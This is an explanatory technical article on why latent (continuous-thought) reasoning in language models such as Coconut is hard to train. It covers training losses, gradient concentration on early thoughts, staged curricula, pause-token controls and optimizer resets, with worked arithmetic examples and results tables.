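# Why latent reasoning is hard to train and scale

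## What latent reasoning is and how a continuous thought is trained

A large language model usually works through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. It produces this text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and researchers call it a chain of thought, or CoT. Latent reasoning replaces some or all of the text with vectors, lists of numbers that the network computes and feeds back into itself without turning them into words. A model trained to work this way is a latent reasoner. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, December 2024, revised August 2026) introduced Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, the design that most later work starts from.

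Latent reasoning is appealing partly because it could take far fewer steps than reasoning in sentences. Hao and colleagues observe that most tokens in a reasoning chain serve fluency while a few require real planning, yet a model uses nearly the same amount of computation on each. Latent reasoning can also pass more information from one step to the next. A written token records only the word the model picked, whereas the vector behind it also carries information about the words it might have picked, which *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) calls "richer distributional context". *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, calls these two problems with text expressive redundancy and a semantic bottleneck. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the same problems motivate latent methods for vision and robotics.

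### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in a table of learned vectors. The vector for the token at position $t$ is its token embedding, $e(x_t)$. The embeddings then pass through a stack of $L$ layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. The value of this vector after a given layer is the hidden state for that layer and position. When no layer is specified, "hidden state" means the last layer's, $h_t$.

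A final matrix $W$ turns $h_t$ into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

To generate text, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again at the new position. The token's embedding is the input to the first layer, and the hidden state that produced the token is not used again.

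Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) explain in *The Temporal Residual* that the finished state of one token never reaches the early layers of the next, because attention at a given layer can only use what the layers below it computed at earlier positions. A single pass through the network therefore can't solve a problem that needs more consecutive operations than its $L$ layers can perform. Writing tokens gets around this limit, because each token produced at the top layer re-enters at the bottom and goes through all $L$ layers again. After $T$ written tokens, the longest chain of dependent operations can grow in proportion to $T \times L$. CoT adds this serial depth, and Cai and colleagues conclude that a standard transformer has to write out any serial computation deeper than the network itself.

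*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) includes a problem in which Mike scores 4 points in his first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20, and the model has to find his total. LaMDA, a model with 137 billion parameters, answered 6 when it had to go straight to a single equation. When it first wrote out that 25% more than 4 is 5, it correctly answered 9. The paper attributes the error to the difficulty of translating the whole question into an equation in one step.

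### Why written text trains in parallel

During training the text already exists, so the training program can give every position the correct preceding tokens, regardless of what the model would have written. This method is called teacher forcing. Because the input at position $t+1$ doesn't depend on the model's output at position $t$, the hardware can process the whole sequence in parallel, one layer at a time. One pass over a thousand-token solution yields about a thousand predictions, each of which can be checked against the correct next token.

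Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that training can run in parallel over positions because no hidden state depends on an equally deep or deeper state at an earlier position. The same restriction makes writing necessary, and it brings no benefit during generation, when tokens have to come one after another anyway.

Training a model on CoT needs no new method, because the worked steps and the answer are both text, and the model learns to predict them with the ordinary loss. A continuous thought lacks the known input and known target that every intermediate step in CoT has.

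### Coconut step by step

Coconut gives the model two modes. In language mode it behaves as an ordinary language model. A special marker in the sequence, at position $i$, opens latent mode, and another, at position $j$, closes it. Between the markers the last hidden state from the previous position takes the place of a token embedding. If $u_t$ is the vector that enters the first layer at position $t$, then

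$$u_t = \begin{cases} e(x_t) & \text{if } t \le i \text{ or } t \ge j \\ h_{t-1} & \text{if } i < t < j \end{cases}$$

and the full input sequence is

$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\; h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{j-2},\; e(x_j), e(x_{j+1}), \dots$$

The $n = j - i - 1$ hidden states fed in between the markers are the continuous thoughts. The first is the network's output at the opening marker. The model takes it as input at the next position, processes it through all $L$ layers while attending to the question, and outputs the second thought. Each thought thus adds another $L$ layers of serial depth, as a written token would. After the closing marker, the model takes token embeddings as input again and writes its answer.

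The network's final normalisation layer keeps the hidden states from growing too large, and Coconut feeds them back as input without further changes. In latent mode the model has no next-token distribution to sample from, although a researcher can still compute $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$ to see which words a thought is close to. At inference, Hao and colleagues start latent mode by placing the opening marker straight after the question. To decide where to place the closing marker, they tried a small classifier trained to end latent mode and a fixed number of thoughts. The two worked about equally well, and they kept the fixed number.

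For a training text of $T$ positions the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=j}^{T-1} \log P(x_{t+1} \mid u_1, \dots, u_t)$$

The sum starts at the closing marker, so the question and the continuous thoughts contribute no terms (the loss is "masked" on them). It covers the text after the thoughts, which consists of any remaining written steps and the answer. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) gives a compact version of this loss with only the answer as a target, but Hao and colleagues apply theirs to all the remaining text. The thoughts receive step-level supervision when the targets include written steps, and outcome supervision when the answer is the only target. Coconut moves from the first to the second, since its training begins with complete written reasoning and replaces the steps in stages.

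The thoughts have no loss term of their own, so they are trained only through the loss on the text that follows them. Feeding a vector back into the model is a differentiable operation, so the gradient (the direction in which to adjust each parameter) can pass from the written tokens back through the last thought and each earlier one to the question. Drawing a token at random would block it. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective trains a thought to make the later text easier to predict, not to compress the sentence it replaced. They hope this allows the model to learn better representations than human wording provides.

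### The two datasets

Most published experiments with continuous thoughts on mathematics use the same training set, GSM8k-Aug. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) built it for *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* because their method needed far more examples than the roughly 7,000 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They prompted GPT-4 80,000 times, each time showing it five random GSM8K problems and asking for five new ones. They discarded malformed output and any problem whose last step disagreed with its stated answer, which left about 379,000 problems. Hao and colleagues list 385,620 training problems, and 385,000 is now the usual figure.

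What sets the data apart is the form of the reasoning, which contains equations and no sentences. In one problem John lets his grass grow from 2 inches to 4, then has it cut back to 2. It grows half an inch a month, and a cut costs 100 dollars. What does he pay per year? The whole trace is

4−2=2, 2/.5=4, 12/4=3, 100*3=300

Suppose training has reached the stage where two continuous thoughts replace the first equation. The first pass takes in the question and the opening marker and produces the first thought. The second pass takes in that thought and produces the second. The third pass takes in the second thought, the closing marker, the three remaining equations and the answer, all under teacher forcing. The loss is computed only in this last pass. In general, $n$ thoughts need $n + 1$ passes. No term in the loss compares either thought with the replaced equation, 4−2=2. The thoughts help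 if they make 2/.5=4, the other remaining equations and the answer more probable.

Yerram and colleagues found that such traces average about 25 tokens. Traces in GSM8k-Aug-NL, a version of the dataset that keeps the sentences, average about 62, and the solutions that an off-the-shelf model wrote for harder problems ran to about 350. Compressing 25 tokens of pure arithmetic into six vectors is an easy case, so trace length matters when judging a paper's claim of parity with written reasoning.

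ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues made for the Coconut paper, tests search instead of arithmetic. Each puzzle is a list of statements about invented categories, followed by a question with two options. From a list of 23 statements, a model might have to pick out these three:

Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus. Is Tom a lempus or a scrompus?

Each puzzle asks which of two categories a named person belongs to, so blind guessing is right half the time. In one puzzle, Tom is a lempus, and twenty other statements make the answer hard to find. For example, terpuses are also fompuses and gerpuses, and a valid chain ends at scrompus, but it starts from Davis rather than Tom. The statements form a directed acyclic graph, and the program that generates it guarantees a path from the named person to the right category and none to the wrong one. The graphs average 23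 nodes and 36 edges, and the shortest path averages 3.8 steps and never exceeds six. The training set holds 17,886 puzzles.

### Three designs that share a name

Researchers use "latent reasoning" for at least three arrangements, and they do not all run into the same difficulties in training.

In Coconut and its descendants, continuous thoughts replace text tokens at some positions in the sequence. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) feeds each hidden state back into the model as Coconut does, but first passes it through a small two-layer network and a normalisation step.

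Latent feedback keeps the tokens. The model writes a token at every position as usual, and the hidden state travels to the next position alongside it. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, give the plainest formula:

$$u_t = e(x_t) + W_f\,\mathrm{rms}(h_{t-1})$$

where rms rescales the state to a standard size and $W_f$ is a learned matrix. Other versions differ in how the two vectors meet. In the full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues the token's embedding acts as a gate that controls how much of each component of the state gets through. Cai and colleagues give the carried state a residual stream of its own, so that it does not compete with the token at the input. All of them keep the ordinary next-token loss at every position, which spares them the problem of positions without a target. Nor do they make generation any deeper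 in principle. Wang and colleagues are explicit that $T$ tokens allow a chain of order $T \times L$ with or without feedback, and that the gain lies in how much each step passes on.

Simple teacher forcing no longer works, because the input at position $t$ includes the finished state from position $t-1$ as well as the correct token. Most designs approximate that state with a few parallel passes over the whole text. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) instead prepares the input states in advance from another model's next-token predictions, which keeps training fully parallel.

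A looped transformer applies the same layers several times at each position before producing an output, which adds depth without lengthening the sequence. Yu and colleagues count Huginn, which repeats a shared block a variable number of times, and Ouro, which builds the loop into pretraining, among the main examples. At each layer in a given round, a position needs from earlier positions only what lower layers have already computed in that round. All positions can therefore go through the rounds in parallel, and teacher forcing still works unchanged.

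Chen and colleagues divide latent reasoning methods into horizontal ones, which reason along the sequence, and vertical ones, which reason through the layers. Latent feedback doesn't fit this scheme well because it runs along the sequence, like Coconut, but keeps producing text throughout.

### Where the trouble starts

In a training update on the grass problem, the dataset supplies equations but no vector for the model to imitate. Shen and colleagues identify this as the central design problem, because the usual loss on reasoning tokens would teach the model to write those tokens. The training signal has to come from the answer or, indirectly, from the written steps, and a method that relies on the steps needs data that includes them.

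The first thought enters a layer that received only token embeddings during pretraining, which Cai and colleagues consider a poor place to inject a state. Each later thought depends on the one before it, so the thoughts can't all be computed in one parallel pass. Hao and colleagues also describe spikes in the training loss when they introduced three thoughts per reasoning step, and Yerram and colleagues cite work in which longer runs of thoughts degenerated into near copies of one another. Hao and colleagues suspect that models pretrained more heavily on language are harder to switch to continuous thoughts, which raises the question of whether recurrence should be part of pretraining from the start.

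Reinforcement learning, the usual last stage of training for reasoning models, is also difficult with continuous thoughts. Methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) sample several answers to one question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Written attempts differ because each token is drawn at random, but a continuous thought is fully determined by what came before it, so every attempt at the grass problem passes through the same vectors unless someone adds noise.

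## Training on the final answer alone

In the grass problem, the token after "4−2=" should be 2, but the two continuous thoughts that replace the equation cannot be marked right or wrong. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of supervising latent reasoning to this lack of an observable ground truth.

A better dataset wouldn't supply the missing target vectors for latent thoughts, because no single correct vector exists. What a hidden state means depends on the weights that process it. Suppose we swap the first two coordinates of a trained latent reasoner's residual stream in every parameter that touches it, from the embedding table to the final matrix $W$. The model gives every text the same probability as before, yet its thoughts are now different vectors. In practice, starting from a particular pretrained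 model settles the order of the coordinates, but not which direction should stand for "the grass has grown 2 inches". *Latent Reasoning in LLMs as a Vocabulary-Space Superposition* (2025) attributes the sharp drop in performance when latent reasoning has no explicit supervision to this lack of structure.

Outcome supervision sidesteps the missing targets by placing no demands on the thoughts themselves. For a question $x$, thoughts $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the loss is

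$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n, y_{<i})$$

Two sequences of thoughts have the same loss if they lead to the same probability for 300, the yearly cost of cutting the grass. This holds even if one encodes the growth of the grass and the number of cuts while the other encodes nothing that the answer depends on.

### GPT-2 without written steps

Earlier work had found that transformers can learn multi-step reasoning from questions and answers alone if they have enough data. Continuous thoughts add serial depth, so Chen and colleagues began with the hypothesis that a capable model with plenty of examples might learn to use them simply because doing so lowers the loss on the answer.

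They tested this with GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on GSM8k-Aug. Every model started from a checkpoint that they had already trained on complete written reasoning for 11 epochs (passes over the dataset), so it had seen the equations before the experiment began. They then placed six continuous thoughts between each question and its answer and trained for up to 25 epochs on the answer loss. Their best accuracies were:

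| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning, then the answer | 43.1% |
| Answer at once, with no reasoning | 18.7% |
| Continuous thoughts, answer loss only | 18.3% and 9.8% (two variants) |
| Continuous thoughts added in stages, answer loss only | 18.7% |
| Answer loss plus a reconstruction loss on the thoughts | 18.2% |
| Answer loss plus a distance loss on the thoughts | 13.1% |

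With six thoughts, the network makes seven passes through its layers before it produces the first answer token, but none of the latent models beat the one that answered after a single pass. The paper isn't clear about its two answer-only variants, OS-Latent and OS-Latent-Proj. A later table gives 18.3% for OS-Latent, so the 9.8% presumably belongs to OS-Latent-Proj. "Proj" suggests a learned projection between the output state and the next input, but Chen and colleagues don't describe one.

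Adding the thoughts gradually didn't help either. Accuracy rose from 13.0% in the first stage to 18.7% in the fifth, then fell to 18.2% by the eighth. Hao and colleagues got a similar result with Coconut, which scored 14.4% on GSM8K without its curriculum of written steps.

The methods in the last two rows of the table do use the written steps. The reconstruction loss trains a second network to write out a step from the corresponding thought, and the distance loss pulls the thought towards the average embedding of the step's tokens. Unlike Coconut, neither method trains the model to predict the remaining steps after its thoughts. Both methods still gave the thoughts information about the right steps, but accuracy didn't improve.

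### Where the gradient goes

Each thought is the output of a pass over the question and the earlier thoughts:

$$z_{k+1} = F(x, z_1, \dots, z_k)$$

A small change to $z_k$ can affect the loss in two ways. The answer tokens attend to the position where $z_k$ entered the network, so the change can reach them directly. It can also alter later thoughts, which then affect the answer. If $g_k$ is the total gradient of the loss with respect to $z_k$, the chain rule gives

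$$g_k = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} + \sum_{m=k+1}^{n} \left(\frac{\partial z_m}{\partial z_k}\right)^{\!\top} g_m$$

The first term covers the direct route through attention, with all other thoughts held fixed. The sum covers the indirect route through the recycled chain. Each matrix $\partial z_m / \partial z_k$ describes how $z_m$ changes with $z_k$ when the thoughts between them are held fixed. The last thought has only the direct term, while the first thought also has a contribution through every later thought.

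In a classical recurrent network, which has no attention, the output depends on the last state and each state depends only on the one before. The equation then reduces to a product:

$$g_1 = \left(\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial z_1}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial z_3}{\partial z_2}\right)^{\!\top} \cdots \left(\frac{\partial z_n}{\partial z_{n-1}}\right)^{\!\top} g_n$$

If each matrix halves the length of the gradient, the gradient at the first of six states is 1/32 as long as the gradient at the last. This vanishing gradient problem gives the earliest steps the weakest training signal.

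Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they measured the length of the gradient at each thought. The gradient was concentrated on the first thought and weak on the second to sixth. They call this gradient attenuation, which sounds like the classical problem, but here the later thoughts receive too little signal.

If $g_2$ to $g_6$ are close to zero, the sum in the equation adds almost nothing to $g_1$ unless its matrices are very large. Most of the gradient at the first thought must then come from the direct route, so the answer depends on the first thought through attention and hardly at all on the later ones. This fits the explanation proposed by Chen and colleagues, that the model takes a shortcut by relying on early thoughts instead of spreading the computation along the chain. The network produces the first thought after one pass over the question. A model that uses only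 this thought gains just one of the six extra passes of depth available, which would explain why it does no better than a model that answers at once.

Chen and colleagues compare the shortcut to gradient starvation, in which a network learns easy features first, which suppresses the learning of harder ones. The loss causes this suppression because, at each answer token, the gradient on the correct token's score is its predicted probability minus one. If an easy feature raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the size of the gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.1, leaving a ninth of the signal for learning any other feature from that example. Training doesn't push the answer tokens to attend to later thoughts that carry no useful information, and without that attention, those thoughts receive little gradient that could make them useful.

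The loss on held-out problems fell early in training, levelled off and then rose. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the point where the early thoughts could no longer help lower the loss and the later ones did not start contributing. But ordinary overfitting would produce the same curve, and the length of a gradient measures only how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a thought. Replacing the later thoughts in a trained model would test for the shortcut more directly. Chen and colleagues call the training dynamics "consistent with" a shortcut when they report the measurements, but in their conclusion they state as a finding that outcome supervision degenerates into shortcuts.

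### Drift away from the written steps

The later thoughts receive so little gradient that the answer loss barely steers them. They still change during training because the weights that produce them also process the question and the answer, so every update to those weights changes the thoughts as a side effect.

Chen and colleagues tracked this movement with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept the first two directions, reducing GPT-2's 768 coordinates to two, and plotted the average of the model's thoughts at each epoch, with the embeddings of written reasoning as a fixed reference. As training went on, the average moved away from the reference region. They call this manifold drift, and they argue that the thoughts lose their connection to meaning because the answer loss constrains them only indirectly.

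A projection of this kind can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so points in the full space are at least as far apart as they look in the plot, and the drift is real. Overlap would have been weaker evidence, since points that coincide in two dimensions can differ in the other 766. However, the plot includes only averages, so it doesn't show whether thoughts for different problems stayed distinct.

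It also doesn't show that drift did any harm. A model might also leave the region of written reasoning if it found better representations than human wording, as Hao and colleagues hoped. Chen and colleagues base their case for harm on the low accuracy and on a separate test. They froze the trained models and taught a decoder to recover the written steps from the thoughts. The decoder did worse on thoughts from answer-only training than on thoughts from a model that had to predict the remaining written steps. With a small transformer as the decoder, the loss was 0.824 for answer-only training and 0.722 for the other model.

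### Why a low loss doesn't prove that thoughts matter

*Mental Imagery That Matters* (Luo, Dugad and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument about what a loss on text can teach. It studies multimodal models with 7 billion parameters that alternate between written reasoning and blocks of continuous vectors meant to work as mental images. The first stage of training pulls each block $z$ towards the embedding of a helper image while the model also learns to predict the text. The second stage uses only the text loss.

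Their argument is that the text loss depends only on the output probabilities, so it can't identify which internal computation produced them. The block is itself a function of the question $q$, the image $v$ and the preceding text $t$, which Luo and colleagues write as $z = G_\theta(q, v, t)$. Whatever the block contributes, a sufficiently expressive network with other parameters $\theta'$ could work out from the same inputs without it:

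$$P_{\theta'}(y \mid q, v, t, z) \approx P_\theta\big(y \mid q, v, t, G_\theta(q, v, t)\big) \quad \text{for every } z$$

The network on the left gives the same answer whatever $z$ is, while the answer from the one on the right may depend completely on $z$. Their text losses are nearly equal, so the training objective does not favor either one. Luo and colleagues add that ignoring the block is a stable state. Once the output no longer changes with $z$, the gradient through $z$ becomes weak or uninformative, and training loses the signal that could bring the block back into use.

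Training the block to match an image embedding doesn't solve this, because the model can reproduce the embedding perfectly without using it to answer. The reconstruction loss in Chen and colleagues' experiments failed in the same way. It made the written steps easier to recover from the thoughts, lowering the small decoder's loss from 0.824 to 0.775, but accuracy stayed at 18.2% and the gradient remained concentrated on the first thought. Chen and colleagues conclude that the thoughts stored the steps for the reconstruction network, but the model still didn't use those thoughts to produce its answer.

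Luo and colleagues also express the collapse as $I(y; z \mid q, v, t) \approx 0$. This conditional mutual information measures how much $z$ reveals about the answer to someone who already knows $q$, $v$ and $t$. Taken literally, it doesn't distinguish a used block from an ignored one if the network computes $z$ deterministically from those three inputs. Anyone who knows the inputs then already knows $z$, so the quantity is zero even when the answer depends heavily on the block. It becomes informative when $z$ varies independently of its inputs, as in Luo and colleagues' tests on four models. In those tests, deleting or swapping blocks usually affected the answer less than equivalent changes to the text.

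The argument also depends on the model being "sufficiently expressive". A single pass has limited depth, so a model that ignores its thoughts should do worse on a hard enough problem. Luo and colleagues' models can get the extra depth from the written reasoning between the blocks. GPT-2 had no such text in the answer-only experiments. Adding written reasoning more than doubled its accuracy, so using the thoughts well should have lowered its loss on new problems. Its failure looks more like an optimisation problem, where a better solution exists but gradient descent doesn't find it. This is less clear for the training problems, where a model can also lower its loss by memorising answers.

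*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains when rewarding only the outcome forces a model's thoughts to contain information about the steps. It studies generated chains of thinking, not continuous thoughts, and uses Fano's inequality, which relates a prediction's error rate to the information behind it. Three conditions must hold: the input alone must not reveal the outcome, training must lower the error rate, and the outcome must depend closely on whether the steps are correct. By analogy, Luo and colleagues' models do not meet the first condition, since the image and text are often enough without the latent block, and GPT-2 does not meet the second, since it still got more than 80% of the problems wrong.

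Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a model relies on what its latent blocks contain. Luo and colleagues' base model averaged 48.9% over nine visual benchmarks. The version trained to produce latent blocks averaged 59.7%, but its answers depended little on the blocks' contents. The researchers suggest that the blocks might help by adding serial computation, dividing the reasoning into steps or changing how the model attends to the image, but their tests don't separate these effects.

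### Larger models and more data

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, and Chen and colleagues list its size as a limitation. They repeated the main comparison on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is roughly ten times larger. Accuracy was 60.20% with written reasoning, 32.98% when the model answered at once, and 33.81% with answer-only thoughts. The larger model solved many more problems than GPT-2 without reasoning, but its gain from written reasoning was also slightly larger, at 27 points compared with 24. Answer-only thoughts recovered less than one point of that gain.

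On ProntoQA, a benchmark of multi-step logical deduction, a model whose latent thoughts were trained only on the final answer scored 78.6%, the same as a model with no reasoning. Written reasoning scored 80.8%, but a latent model that learned from the written steps reached 97.4%, so useful thoughts could have raised the score a lot.

These results extend the accuracy finding to a model with a billion parameters and to a second kind of task. The gradient measurements and the PCA plot come from GPT-2 alone, so the explanation for the failure has less support at larger scale than the failure itself. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that methods with weaker supervision were more likely to bypass their latent thoughts on both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. But both methods in their weaker group, Coconut and CODI, learn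 from written reasoning. Luo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models also learned from written reasoning, as well as images. Their results are evidence that larger models can ignore latent vectors, but they don't repeat the answer-only test.

More data might matter as much as a larger model. *CoT Information*, a theoretical paper, shows that learning from intermediate steps can require far fewer examples than learning from inputs and outputs alone, because the steps help rule out wrong hypotheses about how inputs lead to answers. Answer-only training could therefore be slow rather than impossible. Chen and colleagues' experiments don't show whether a set of questions and answers much larger than GSM8k-Aug would be enough.

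## Replacing written steps with continuous ones in stages

Answer-only training introduces all six thoughts at once and leaves no text that depends on any particular step. Coconut starts from complete written solutions and replaces the steps with continuous thoughts one at a time, beginning with the first, so the remaining written steps still contribute to the loss. Researchers call this staged schedule a curriculum.

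### One problem, stage by stage

Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs, uses 9 of the eggs and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. How much does she earn? The written solution has three steps,

4*6=24, 24−9=15, 15*2=30

and the answer is 30. On maths problems Hao and colleagues swap each step for two thoughts, so this example takes four successive forms:

| Stage | Thoughts after the question | Text that the loss covers | Passes per update |
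|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4*6=24, 24−9=15, 15*2=30, answer 30 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 24−9=15, 15*2=30, answer 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 15*2=30, answer 30 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | answer 30 | 7 |

At stage 1, the first number the model has to predict after the thoughts is 24. The question doesn't contain 24 and the equation that produced it has been removed, so the two thoughts lower the loss if they carry the product of 4 and 6. The rest of the text is easier to predict, because teacher forcing shows the model the correct 24 before it has to predict 15. At stage 2, the first number is 15. The model already has two thoughts that help it produce 24, so the two new ones only have to add the subtraction. The old thoughts continue to carry 24 only if it helps with what comes next.

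For a problem with question $x$, steps $S_1, \dots, S_K$, answer $y$ and $c$ thoughts per step, the loss at stage $k$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\log P(S_{m+1}, \dots, S_K, y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{kc}), \qquad m = \min(k, K)$$

The minimum covers solutions with fewer steps than the stage number. A two-step problem, for example, has no written steps left to remove at stage 3. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) uses the same rule, and its surplus thoughts have no corresponding step.

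On GSM8K, Hao and colleagues train for six epochs at stage 0 and three at each of stages 1 to 3. To handle long solutions, they then add a last stage that keeps six thoughts and deletes any text left before the answer. This doesn't change the egg problem, but it removes 100*3=300 from the four-step grass problem without adding any thoughts. On the logic tasks ProntoQA and ProsQA, where no solution has more than six steps, they use one thought per step and six stages of five epochs each.

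Training stays in the last stage until epoch 50, so on GSM8K about 35 of the 50 epochs use only the answer loss, which fails when training starts with it. The curriculum changes the weights this final phase starts from, which supports the view that answer-only training fails because of poor optimisation. Learning to solve the problems in writing first isn't enough, since the answer-only models of Chen and colleagues had also done that.

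### Removing text a token at a time

The schedule comes from stepwise internalization, which Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. A model first learns to write out its reasoning. Training then deletes tokens from the beginning of that reasoning, without replacing them with continuous thoughts, until the model has to answer directly from the question.

For 12 × 34, the written steps are 48 and 360, with each number's digits reversed: 8 4 + 0 6 3. After one token is deleted, the model must start from the 4, and after six it must produce the answer, 8 0 4 (408 reversed), directly. With eight tokens deleted per epoch, GPT-2 reached 99% accuracy on multiplying two nine-digit numbers, compared with zero when it was trained to answer directly. On GSM8K, the gains over direct answering varied. GPT-2 improved from 13% to 30% and Mistral 7B from 38% to 51%,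 but Phi-3 3.8B improved only from 28% to 31%, although it reached 74% with written steps.

Each deletion changes the task, so even a model that fits the current stage perfectly starts the next one with a higher loss. Deng and colleagues smoothed the transition by deleting one or more extra tokens about 2% of the time, which exposes the model to later stages early. In their tests on seven-digit multiplication, accuracy still fell to zero at one point but then recovered, whereas without smoothing it never fully recovered. Training also failed to converge when they deleted 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight. On nine-digit multiplication, one run solved the task and another that differed only in its random seed failed.

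Deleting from the end of the written reasoning also did much worse than deleting from the start. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the computation behind early tokens across the whole question, but has to fit the computation behind late tokens into the few positions just before the answer. Coconut also deletes from left to right, but it removes a whole step at a time and replaces it with continuous thoughts.

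### What the curriculum contributes

Hao and colleagues removed parts of their method one by one, using GPT-2 throughout. The last row shows stepwise internalization, and its GSM8K score comes from Deng and colleagues' experiments.

| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once, no curriculum | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Pause tokens, no curriculum | 16.4% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
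| Continuous thoughts, no curriculum | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Curriculum, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Curriculum with continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Stepwise internalization | 30.0% | 99.8% | 98.2% |

Without the curriculum, a model that uses continuous thoughts does no better than one that answers immediately on any of the three tasks, and it does far worse on ProntoQA. The size of the ProntoQA gap probably depends on the set-up, since Chen and colleagues' answer-only model scored 78.6% there.

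The pause tokens are the most informative control. A pause token is a learned symbol with the same embedding in every problem. It gives the model an extra position to compute in, but the model doesn't feed the top layer's hidden state back to the bottom layer, so six pause tokens add no serial depth and the hardware can process them in one pass. If Coconut works because it feeds hidden states back, pause tokens trained under the same curriculum should do much worse.

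On the logic tasks, Coconut's continuous thoughts show no clear advantage over pause tokens. Coconut leads by 0.4 points on ProsQA, less than the 0.8 points by which the pause-token runs varied, and pause tokens are marginally ahead on ProntoQA. A model that gets nothing in place of the removed steps also scores above 95% on both tasks, so nearly all of the gain comes from the curriculum. Hao and colleagues conclude that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on these tasks.

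The results differ on GSM8K, where Coconut scores 17.6 points more than a model that answers immediately. The curriculum alone accounts for 5.1 of those points, the extra positions for another 2.5, and the recycled hidden states for the remaining 10.0. The recycled states add this much only with the curriculum. Without it, a model that uses them scores two points below one that uses pause tokens.

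Even the ten points may overstate what recurrence adds. Stepwise internalization uses no continuous thoughts or extra positions, yet it reaches 30.0%, compared with 21.6% for Coconut's coarser schedule without thoughts. Hao and colleagues suggest that removing the text token by token, along with a few other tricks, makes training easier. They left combining that finer schedule with continuous thoughts to future work, so their table doesn't show how much of the ten points would remain.

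*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reran the main comparison and found similar results. Pause tokens scored 95.4% on ProsQA and 26.4% on GSM8K, compared with Coconut's 98.0% and 35.7%. Skipping the thoughts at test time barely changed Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA's graph puzzles (97.8%) but cut it to 7.7% on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, so the trained model needs its thoughts only for the arithmetic.

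The curriculum's loss may itself encourage the model to bypass the thoughts, because it covers the answer from stage 1 and the model can learn to reach that answer largely from the question. Cui and colleagues restricted the loss in the early stages to the next written step and reused data across stages. Together, but not separately, these changes made the model depend on the thoughts, and adding noise to them now cut accuracy on ProsQA to about 4%. Without noise, accuracy was 93.6%, down from 97.8% before the changes.

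Replacing written steps gradually does not help by itself. Chen and colleagues' staged training reached a peak accuracy of 18.7% when the loss covered only the answer, and 31.2% when it also covered the remaining written steps. The text that follows the continuous thoughts has to depend on what they compute. In the second run, replacing the first step caused the largest drop in accuracy, from 43.1% with full written reasoning to 25.2% at the first stage. Accuracy then climbed to its peak at the sixth stage.

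### Why the optimizer has to forget

The same curriculum reached only 24.7% when Chen and colleagues left the optimizer running from one stage to the next. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Most language models train with AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every parameter: $a$, the average of recent gradients (the momentum), and $b$, the average of their squares. Leaving aside weight decay, each update is

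$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{a}{\sqrt{b} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Dividing by $\sqrt{b}$ keeps updates at a similar size whether gradients are large or small. With common settings, a new gradient makes up 10% of $a$ but only 0.1% of $b$, so $b$ has a much longer memory.

Just after a stage switch, both averages still reflect gradients from the previous stage, which can give updates the wrong size or direction. Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady and becomes ten times larger when a written step is removed. The momentum adjusts within a few dozen updates, but $b$ still reflects the old, small gradients. After about 17 updates, the weight is moving roughly five times as far per update as it should. If the gradient shrinks instead, the old value of $b$ keeps the updates too small for hundreds of updates. If the gradient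 changes direction, the momentum keeps moving the weight the wrong way for a while. Coconut follows Deng and colleagues in clearing both averages whenever the stage changes. On seven-digit multiplication, Deng and colleagues' run without resets fell to zero accuracy and stayed there.

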